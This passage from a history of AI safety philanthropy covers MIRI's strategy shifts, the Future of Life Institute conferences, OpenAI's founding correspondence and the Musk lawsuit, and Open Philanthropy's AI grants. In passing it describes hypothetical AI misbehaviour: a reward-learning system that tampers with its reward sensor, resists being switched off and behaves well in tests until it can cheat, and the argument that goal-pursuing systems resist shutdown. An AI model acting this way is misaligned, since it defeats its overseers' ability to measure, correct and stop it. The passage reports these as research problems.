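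Karnofsky considered reducing extinction risks a promising field for philanthropy, and suggested that donors committed to the cause put their money into a fund reserved for future groups in that field. He thought that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than giving, partly because it would push the staff to improve.

Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in its writings. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he described reforms such as a strategic plan, a donor database and regular checks of the bank accounts by several people. When he first telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

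Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded. Muehlhauser thought many of the reforms could have come earlier and cheaply. The institute survived long enough to hire him only because loyal donors kept giving, but those donors had also paid for years of poor management without insisting on change.

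Yudkowsky replied that a mistake in the mathematics of a powerful AI would do similar damage whether or not its designers called it a tool. A commenter who worked as a system administrator said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done the same, and their leading models now work as agents as well as answering questions.

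### Selling the conference

Singularity University, a Californian organisation that taught courses on new technology, had offered to buy the Summit. In mid-2012 the institute opened negotiations and provisionally decided to do less outreach. The sale closed in December. A month later the institute renamed itself MIRI, because the buyer also had "Singularity" in its name. It also moved its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

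MIRI (2013) explained the new strategy that April, after consulting more than 20 outside advisers. The Summits had brought its message to thousands of people, but it was unclear what further outreach would add. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was already doing more of this outreach, and a new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was starting at Cambridge. MIRI could not match the prestige of either university. It decided to concentrate on mathematical problems in alignment, but reversed that decision a decade later when it turned to the public.

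Mathematics also helped the institute attract interest despite its lack of standing, since a mathematician can become interested in a clearly stated problem without believing that AI threatens anyone. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI's posting it. MIRI expected small research workshops to cost about $5,000 each.

MIRI acknowledged that it would have kept running the Summit if nobody had bought it, so the sale was less deliberate than the strategy suggests. No Summit took place in 2013, and by the end of that year Singularity University had not scheduled another.

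Karnofsky returned to the question of audience in October 2013, when he, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, and he asked whether MIRI was engaging the right community. In the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky says he had never had much hope of handing a future AI project results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. He wanted a community that did research rather than one that influenced other people.

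Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also argued that building safety in from the beginning would make the technical work easier but require much more outreach, because somebody would first have to persuade the developers. Amodei questioned the need to start from scratch. He expected a company such as Google to build powerful vision systems by statistical learning within 10 or 20 years, and was not convinced that using such a component would make a larger system dangerous. Both were concerned with the people most likely to build AI, whom MIRI had largely given up trying to persuade.

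### What the outreach had achieved

In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser distinguished direct outreach, which tells people about the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, from indirect outreach, which introduces them to related ideas, such as effective altruism or better reasoning, that may later make the problem easier to grasp. He thought most audiences would have to absorb too many unfamiliar ideas to reach the conclusion.

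| Effort in 2013 | Kind | What MIRI counted | Muehlhauser's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New website | Direct | 28,613 visitors a month, up from 14,843 at the old address | Clearly worthwhile |
| Talks at two universities and three technology companies | Direct | About 145 listeners in all | No specific evidence of benefit beyond contact with existing supporters |
| Talks at the Effective Altruism Summit | Direct | About 50 listeners | Worthwhile; some donations followed |
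| Two Bay Area events | Direct | About 65 and 75 guests, mostly close friends of MIRI | Useful for existing ties, but no major press stories |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | Indirect | More than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters handed out; perhaps 100–400 people a month went on to the website | The most common first contact among new donors and researchers |

The last of these was a novel that Yudkowsky published free online, in which Harry Potter applies scientific reasoning to magic. Whenever someone first gave money or did useful research, Muehlhauser asked how they had come across MIRI. The most common answer was the novel, followed by Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. As far as he could tell, conversations about superintelligence at networking events had produced "negligible value".

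Muehlhauser called his review personal and qualitative, and warned that better data might overturn its conclusions. He had questioned only people who had already become useful, so he could not tell what share of the novel's readers became useful. The comparison also favoured older work, because the novel had been gathering readers since 2010 while some of the direct efforts were only months old. A count of MIRI's new donors and researchers would also have missed someone like Hassabis, who used the Summit to find an investor. The review is decent evidence about how to recruit supporters for MIRI, but it gives little guidance on how to influence the people building AI.

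### Leaving the persuasion to others

The conversations with Karnofsky continued in January 2014, when he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he preferred to focus on global catastrophic risks, a wider category than existential risks, and that he saw no very sharp line between the two. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records the discussion. The choice of category affects where the money goes, because a donor who cares mostly about the far future will rank extinction far above a disaster that humanity survives. The three men discussed this by email (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014), and Karnofsky conceded that GiveWell had been somewhat tight-lipped about the value of the far future. He said this was because he found his view hard to put into words, not for public relations. He later changed his mind about AI and directed large grants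 to the field.

By mid-2014, MIRI was confident that others could persuade people of the risks from AI. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), it left most public outreach to the Oxford and Cambridge centres, the new Future of Life Institute, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell was raising these risks with colleagues at AI conferences. MIRI had heard that some researchers were now asking what they and their students could do about them, and hoped to answer with a technical research agenda.

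MIRI put more effort into cultivating donors as it cut back on public outreach. It aimed to raise $1.7 million in 2014, more than three times the institute's annual spending when Karnofsky first asked about its accounts. A one-day online fundraiser in May brought in about $110,000 in gifts and another $61,000 in matching funds and prizes. Corporate sponsorship looked unpromising because MIRI's work had little commercial use. MIRI planned to look after existing donors better, hire a full-time director of development and search for new donors, although it did not expect the search to produce any that year.

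## Private conferences and the turn to lab founders, 2014–2017

MIRI had left public outreach to groups including the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which soon sought out the people building AI. FLI held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015, with about 80 attendees. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had helped to found, co-organised it. Tallinn also paid for what CRASSH, a humanities research centre at the university, described as a "private conference".

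### How the meeting was meant to work

In 2015, professors who publicly voiced worry about superintelligent machines risked looking foolish to colleagues, and company founders risked bad press. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House Rule to encourage candid discussion. Nobody was to share a talk or remark without the speaker's permission.

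The choice of hosts probably helped as well. The eleven-member scientific committee included Stuart Russell, the research directors of Google and Microsoft, and all three founders of DeepMind (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman), but not Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Tallinn. A sceptical researcher could therefore accept an invitation from the leaders of the field without seeming to join the people who had been warning about AI for years. Serving on the committee also made hosts of DeepMind's founders, who were obvious targets of persuasion.

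| Session | Speakers | Panellists included |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning: overview | Ryan Calo on law, Erik Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on human-level AI, Russell on the long-term future | |
| Saturday, late afternoon: AI and the economy | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne | Robin Hanson |
| Sunday morning: how and when human-level AI might arrive | Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell | Sutton, Francesca Rossi |
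| Sunday, late afternoon: "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | Bostrom, Bart Selman, Tallinn, Musk | Legg, Yudkowsky, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge |
| Monday morning: law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff, David Vladeck | Google's general counsel, Kent Walker |

The most speculative session came after a day and a half on more ordinary questions. On Sunday morning, Hassabis and others discussed timing, and the organisers put off any question about machines' goals until the late afternoon. Attendees had more than two hours on both Saturday and Sunday to talk on the beach. The group photograph includes Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, as well as Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the DeepMind founders.

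The meeting is hard to assess because the rule that protected candour also kept the discussions off the public record. Some speakers later released their slides, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone changed their mind. They can only examine what the participants signed, wrote and funded afterwards.

### A letter that almost anyone could sign

FLI released an open letter the following week. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories on January 11, including the DeepMind founders, Russell, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, also signed. The total eventually passed 11,000.

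The letter, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. Most of it is about progress and its benefits, including the possible end of disease and poverty. The signatories recommend research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and their firmest sentence is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mention harm only as "potential pitfalls". The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "extinction" or "superintelligence". The signatories did not ask companies to slow down or governments to regulate.

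This is why Yudkowsky could sign the same page as LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of extinction, and why we can infer so little from a signature about what the signatory feared. CRASSH's account was even more reassuring. It placed human-level AI decades or even centuries away and added that the public should have a voice in the decisions, although the conference had just excluded the press.

The attached research agenda was bolder. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work into a short-term and a long-term half. The short-term half deals with jobs, law, weapons and privacy, and with four technical problems:

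- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to pick up as much dirt as possible might empty its container and clean up the same dirt again.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

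The long-term half of the paper covers the concerns of Bostrom and MIRI under the same four headings. Under "control", for instance, it explains that a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off. A reader who had accepted the vacuum cleaner's problem as ordinary engineering met a much more alarming version of it a few pages later.

Russell and colleagues compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying if the chance of a fire isn't negligible, so readers didn't have to believe superintelligence was near. They also quoted a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers, whose members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more work on it. Some people had already called the agenda "anti-AI", a label they firmly rejected in the paper.

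In July 2015 FLI published a more forceful letter, which called for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Hassabis and LeCun, according to FLI's review of the year (Conn 2015). But a weapons ban would barely constrain a company that did not plan to build weapons. No letter that year tested whether the same people would accept limits on their main product.

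### Musk's ten million dollars

At the end of the conference, Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research. In the press release, reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he cited "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and said he agreed. This was a generous summary of the researchers' letter, which did not use the word "safety". The theory of change depended on scientists' endorsements bringing in money for more science, as happened here.

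The letter can hardly have convinced Musk, though, because he had made his remark about summoning a demon the previous autumn, and CSER (2015) already described him as an adviser. The conference more plausibly influenced when he gave, how much, and to whom.

FLI opened the competition to teams anywhere in the world. Applicants first submitted short outlines, and outside experts then reviewed full proposals from those who passed this stage. Nearly 300 teams applied, and on July 1 FLI announced first-round awards to 37 of them, worth $7 million in total. Open Philanthropy also contributed. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the write-up of that contribution, describes the call for proposals as following directly from the conference and Musk's gift.

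Most of the money was for technical work. The winners included well-known academics such as Thomas Dietterich, president of the AAAI, the main association of AI researchers. One project received $136,000 to study how people could keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons. But the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* puts the grant for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre at $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the round. The grant went to Bostrom's institute and to CSER, which had helped organise the conference. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that it would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI.

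Newspapers did not keep the careful tone. The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, the sort that the ban on journalists had been meant to avoid. As a famous donor, Musk brought the subject far more attention than the letter could have, and tied it to his own way of talking about AI.

### Asilomar and the return to Puerto Rico

FLI held its second large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where the participants agreed on 23 principles. The organisers drew up a list from existing reports and proposals, the participants revised it before and during the meeting, and FLI kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Asilomar was much less private than Puerto Rico. More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by January 31, according to CSER (2017), which also directed readers to videos of the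 talks.

Its language was also stronger than that of the letter two years earlier. Under one principle, people must plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to the expected harm, and under another, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The letter had contained nothing similar. But the principles were not binding and had no means of enforcement, and a 90% rule excludes any proposal that a tenth of the room dislikes. A few company leaders could have blocked almost anything by voting with some of the academics.

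California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. In January 2019 FLI returned to Puerto Rico for a six-day meeting called Beneficial AGI. The 2017 conference had been called Beneficial AI, so the new title added general intelligence, which the 2015 letter had avoided naming as a danger.

### Bostrom's readers among the technology leaders

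By the time of the first conference, several guests had probably read *Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute's *Events work* lists a talk on the book that Bostrom gave at Harvard in September 2014. A month earlier, Musk had recommended the book on Twitter and written that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

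In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called Musk's warnings about AI "hysterical" and thought disease and violence were much more likely to cause disaster. A reporter relayed his remarks to Musk in a message that now appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and from the company's own releases.

In Altman's case, the emails begin three months after the blog post and start from the same worry. This suggests that the book may have influenced his plans, which praise alone would not show.

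### From fear of Google to OpenAI

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

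In his email, Altman accepted the premise that it matters enormously who develops advanced AI first, but he proposed building another lab rather than persuading the leading one to be careful.

Altman's plan of June 24 made safety "a first-class requirement" and would give control of the technology to five people: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy. Altman also wanted to release a public letter about regulation, but only after the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

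TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a copy of The Verge's list of trial exhibits, gives more detail. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. Musk called governance critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. In November Musk suggested an independent non-profit, but in another email that month he said an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI later published that email to show that he had doubted the non-profit from the beginning.

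Much of the correspondence is about hiring and looking strong enough to compete. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in commitments, since a smaller figure would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not, and eventually gave at least $38 million. On December 11, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Sutskever promised to join the same day.

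An objection from the safety side arrived within weeks. On January 2, 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world more dangerous, and sent him an essay on the subject. Sutskever told his colleagues in reply that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup." The warning changed how the founders explained their openness to one another, but not the project itself.

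### What the witnesses remembered

The lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about digital life. Musk said this conversation took place in 2015 (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026), and claimed to have explained his fears to President Obama that year (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Altman testified in May that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions (Fortune, 2026).

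These are recollections from two rivals with a great deal of money at stake, eleven years later. The emails of 2015 and early 2016 support the general picture, because they show plainly that both men feared Google would develop advanced AI first. They contain no mention of Page's insult. The archive's 2015 emails also contain no mention of the Puerto Rico conference, the open letter or Bostrom's book, but lawyers and OpenAI selected which emails were released, and people rarely write down where they got an idea. The earliest written proposal is Altman's, which fits poorly with the story that OpenAI began with Musk's quarrel with Page.

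On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk had demanded $150 billion, to go to a charitable trust, and the unwinding of OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). The court did not settle which version is right because, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out, it decided the case on a deadline and not on whether the founders had broken a promise.

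### Respectability or a race

FLI believes the Puerto Rico meeting made AI safety respectable. Before it, Conn writes, relatively few AI researchers were thinking about the subject, and by the end nearly everyone present had signed the letter. But FLI is not the best judge of its own event, and people who accept such an invitation are more likely than most to sign. There is better evidence from outside the meeting, since the AAAI printed the letter in its magazine and established professors competed for the grants.

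Even so, the field had begun to take up the subject earlier. The AAAI had convened its own panel in 2008, and two of the organisers in Puerto Rico, Horvitz and Selman, had chaired it. Ten million dollars would also have attracted applicants whose views had not changed. The meeting probably sped up a shift already under way among academics. The evidence that it influenced the companies is thinner, since nothing that came out of the conference required DeepMind or Google to do anything expensive.

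On a darker reading, the same arguments convinced ambitious people that AI was worth racing for. Altman's first email is strong evidence for this, and so are Musk's emails from February 2016, in which he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, disaster becomes more likely the more teams dread a rival's success, and Musk described almost exactly that dread in his emails.

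Safety also helped OpenAI recruit. Brockman's notes show that OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year plus a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. DeepMind had offered one of them $250,000, and Facebook had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. According to Altman, recruits were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. A competitor with no such mission would have had to pay far more to hire the same people.

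The link from the conference to OpenAI is weaker. Sutskever and Musk both attended the meeting in Puerto Rico. Sutskever signed the letter while at Google and spoke at an FLI dinner in June 2015, half a year before he changed employers. But the caption of the group photograph names neither Altman nor Brockman, and Musk had feared AI before the meeting. If the safety network helped to create OpenAI, it probably did so more through Bostrom's book and years of argument than through the three-day conference. Somebody might well have started a rival to DeepMind anyway, given what Google and Facebook were already spending, though perhaps later and without a non-profit's charter.

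In December 2016 Musk told associates at his company Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast, and that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency. When he sought control of a planned for-profit version the following September, Brockman and Sutskever objected with an argument he had made himself. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

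## How Open Philanthropy chose and framed its AI grants, 2015–2022

By 2016 Musk's efforts on AI safety were going mainly into OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private donor to the field on his scale, though it soon became one itself. Its leader, Karnofsky, had explained at length in 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. In May 2016 he announced that Open Philanthropy would place a larger bet on AI that year than on any of its other causes.

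### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky's strongest reason for doubting the institute's views in 2012 was that no recognised experts endorsed them. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he used to assume every important subject has such experts, so he inferred that they had good counterarguments and had not bothered to state them. His own distinction between tools and agents seemed likely to be one of those counterarguments.

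Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. Most of their colleagues had no particular argument against MIRI, but were not interested in the subject or feared looking unserious if they discussed it. Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication, found its message much like MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and none of the researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky read used the tool argument. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that AI researchers had no hidden rebuttal.

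Technical progress had also weakened his case. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, looked as if it might produce agents more easily than tools. He had assumed that people could usually inspect how a program reached its answers, but deep learning made that much harder.

Karnofsky's change of mind is one of the best documented in the history of AI safety, because he wrote down his views both before and after it. It also fits the theory of change behind elite persuasion. Tallinn's arguments did not persuade him in 2011, but a respected professor's agreement and a well-attended conference later did, and large sums of money followed.

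His evidence was mostly an absence of rebuttals, though, which is weaker than positive support. An earlier review, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the problem. It treated the Puerto Rico letter as a reason for concern if the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, and also if they did not, since they had then evidently failed to engage with the question. On this reasoning only a detailed rebuttal could have lowered the estimate, and researchers seldom write detailed rebuttals of ideas that do not interest them.

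### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy compared causes by how much was at stake, how little other people were doing, and how much additional work could achieve. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky went through these criteria in turn.

Karnofsky's argument for the cause's importance depended on transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he explained that he wanted a broader term than superintelligence. AI that could do the jobs behind more than half of the world's wages, at a similar cost, would count as transformative even if it lacked many human abilities.

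He expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole, but worried about two kinds of catastrophe. Governments or terrorists might misuse the technology, or a system might cause an accident by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, and he said he might change his mind within a year. Job losses mattered less to him because they would probably come gradually and other people were already paying attention to them.

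The cause was neglected. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and few people in such groups had much experience in mainstream AI research. But Karnofsky saw a chance that the well-funded AI labs would end up doing all the useful work themselves, which would make his grants unnecessary.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and current safety research might not apply to the methods used by then. He became more hopeful after advisers described problems that researchers could already study. In one, a system that learns from rewards discovers that it can make its reward sensor always report the maximum, and then avoids being switched off. The system might behave perfectly in tests because it had not yet had a chance to tamper with the sensor.

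Even if such research proved useless, paying for it would train people who could work on the danger later. This field-building became the programme's main strategy. Daniel Dewey, the officer in charge of the programme, gave a further reason for it in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He observed that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term future to see which efforts help, but a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing. That is an advantage, although the danger may still grow faster than the field.

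Karnofsky knew of few grants he could make quickly. He had more money than staff to spend it, so in 2016 he mainly committed senior employees' time, with a review planned after about a year. Those employees would get to know researchers, look into the few grants that were ready, and study how earlier philanthropists had helped technical fields grow. Dewey later described the programme's academic grants as "relationship-based".

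### The one-in-ten estimate

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He wrote that without this belief, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority.

Surveys supported the same view. In one, leading AI researchers estimated the year by which there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky did not rely on these numbers, because the respondents seemed to have answered without much thought and might be unusually enthusiastic about the technology.

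Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends. With three other young researchers, they listed abilities that AI still lacked and considered how someone might achieve each one. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that deep learning and perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough. The group's combined opinions suggested a probability of 10% or higher.

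In 2012 he had rejected appeals to tiny probabilities as Pascal's mugging. He now replied that 10% was not tiny, and that he could tell it apart from smaller probabilities. For example, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. He would also have lowered his 10% estimate if the list of missing abilities had been longer and more varied.

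Karnofsky admitted that outsiders could not check most of this, since it came from conversations nobody had written up. His objection to the surveys also applies to his advisers, who were young researchers excited about deep learning. Two of them, Amodei and Olah, later helped found Anthropic. But a biased group can still be right, and progress since 2016 has made the 10% estimate look cautious, with about ten years of the forecast period left.

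### Betting on rare successes

Open Philanthropy had explained its approach to such gambles a month earlier, in a post by Karnofsky on hits-based giving. This means funding many projects that are likely to fail in the hope that a few succeed on a very large scale. Karnofsky considered a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths to be as good as another of the same size that was certain to prevent 500. His historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's support for the development of the contraceptive pill. He conceded that we may remember these cases because they succeeded.

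An invented example applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a donor who can already prevent a death for $2,000, the rate in Karnofsky's illustration, is considering a $10 million grant to a research centre. To match that rate, the centre must prevent 5,000 deaths on average. Suppose also that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in time for the centre's work to matter, and that an accident with it would kill a billion people. The grant matches the donor's existing option if the centre then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing an accident that would otherwise have happened, because 0.1 × 1/20,000 × 1 billion = 5,000.

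But nobody can tell whether the centre has one chance in 20,000 of preventing the accident or one in 20 million. At one in 20 million, the grant prevents five deaths on average, at a cost of $2 million each. The centre might also do harm, perhaps by inspiring a careless competitor. If it has one chance in 10,000 of preventing the accident and one in 8,000 of causing it, the grant causes 2,500 more deaths than it prevents, on average.

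Karnofsky's 10% covers only the chance that transformative AI arrives. His posts do not estimate the chance that a grant changes what happens next. He recommended considering each project's worst plausible result as well as its best, and being more cautious when the worst was very bad. That helps a donor notice a possible harm, but not estimate how likely a grant is to help or do harm.

Donors can correct such guesses only slowly from experience. Ten grants in a row will fail about 35% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, and about 82% of the time if each has a 2% chance. A donor who has seen ten failures therefore still cannot be sure which kind of portfolio they have. Researchers could at least try to count the successes, as *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed.

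The organisation has since become a little more cautious. *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current version of the 2016 post, says the organisation's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to prefer safer grants. It lists successes in protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare, and disappointments in malaria research and pandemic policy, but includes no AI safety grants in either list.

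### The case for keeping quiet

Karnofsky thought that drawing attention to AI risk could easily do harm. He believed that earlier publicity had already led to exaggerated media coverage, and that more publicity could push governments to regulate too soon. He thought regulation in 2016 would probably be unhelpful because it might slow down systems that did much good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed such rules might then become hostile to any discussion of the danger.

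That last fear was the most serious for his plan, because he wanted leading AI researchers to do much of the safety work themselves. He was wary even of his own future grantees, because policy experts he paid to study misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible.

He still saw a case for early policy work, because some governments might regulate too soon anyway. He was interested in institutions that could give them sound advice, even if the advice was to do nothing for the foreseeable future. Open Philanthropy was still worried about early regulation in January 2019, when it paid to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists, among the grant's risks, the possibility that CSET's work would itself bring on premature regulation.

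Open Philanthropy was willing to fund confrontation in other causes. It supported campaigns that pressed food companies to stop keeping hens in cages, and activists who fought local opposition to new housing. Karnofsky wrote in his post on hits-based giving that a funder looking for big successes should not go out of its way to avoid controversy. AI may have differed because Open Philanthropy needed years of willing help from AI researchers, whereas the cage-free campaigners needed only a policy change from egg buyers.

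The argument for silence fits less well with the 20-year estimate. Karnofsky expected that once transformative AI was very close, many people would be intensely aware of its risks and work to reduce them. If so, there was no hurry to warn the public. But he had also made AI a priority because it might arrive soon, and he wanted to start early because fields take decades to grow. Public movements and laws can take just as long, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2008. Karnofsky's reasons for starting research early therefore also applied to warning the public, unless publicity would do more harm than good in the meantime. He thought it would, but he had little evidence either way.

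### Twenty-five confidential conversations

Early in 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff sought feedback on their plans from AI researchers they did not know well, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. By May they had asked for 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

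Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the subject but seemed broadly supportive. A couple were highly sceptical, and a few well-known researchers who the staff suspected were sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky was slightly more confident in the plan afterwards.

Two strong sceptics out of 25 is 8%, but if the missing ten were all strong sceptics too, the share would be 12 out of 35, or 34%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, since some of those ten conversations may not have taken place yet. The researchers also had a reason to be polite, because they were talking to a potential source of grants. Because the conversations were confidential, outsiders cannot judge how warm the support was.

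But Karnofsky was less interested in a percentage than in whether experts had a decisive argument he had missed, and one good conversation could have revealed it. None of the 25 people consulted, many of them senior, offered one, which is fair evidence that no such argument was common knowledge in the field. The evidence would be stronger if the people most likely to have one had agreed to talk.

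### Where the money went

These were the programme's grants of more than $10 million up to the end of 2022:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University | January 2019 | $55.0 million | Launch of CSET, over five years |
| Georgetown University | August 2021 | $38.9 million | General support for CSET, over three years |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30.0 million | General support over three years, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
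| Various researchers | April 2022 | $14.5 million | Alignment projects on deep learning systems |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | March 2022 | $13.3 million | Research on trends in AI and their effects |
| University of California, Berkeley | January 2021 | $12.0 million | Five more years of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Redwood Research | August 2022 | $10.7 million | General support for a non-profit that works on alignment |

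Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants to several other groups. Russell's centre received $5.6 million to get started three months after Karnofsky's announcement, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. MIRI, which Karnofsky had once advised people not to fund, received $3.75 million in October 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a $5.2 million grant in November 2022 to the non-profit that organised the following year's statement on extinction.

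Open Philanthropy also gave CSET $8 million in January 2021, bringing the think tank's total to about $102 million. That is almost a third of the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had given to the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Karnofsky had written mostly about technical research in 2016, but a new policy institute with an experienced leader could use far more money than a professor with a few students. All seven large grants paid for research, expert advice or a lab, and none paid for a campaign aimed at voters.

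*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an outside analysis from 2022, fitted a straight line to the yearly spending totals from 2015 to 2021 and found an increase of about $9 million a year. Spending grew unevenly, and the line accounts for only 42% of the variation. With seven data points, a single grant the size of CSET's can also change the slope substantially.

### Dependence on one donor

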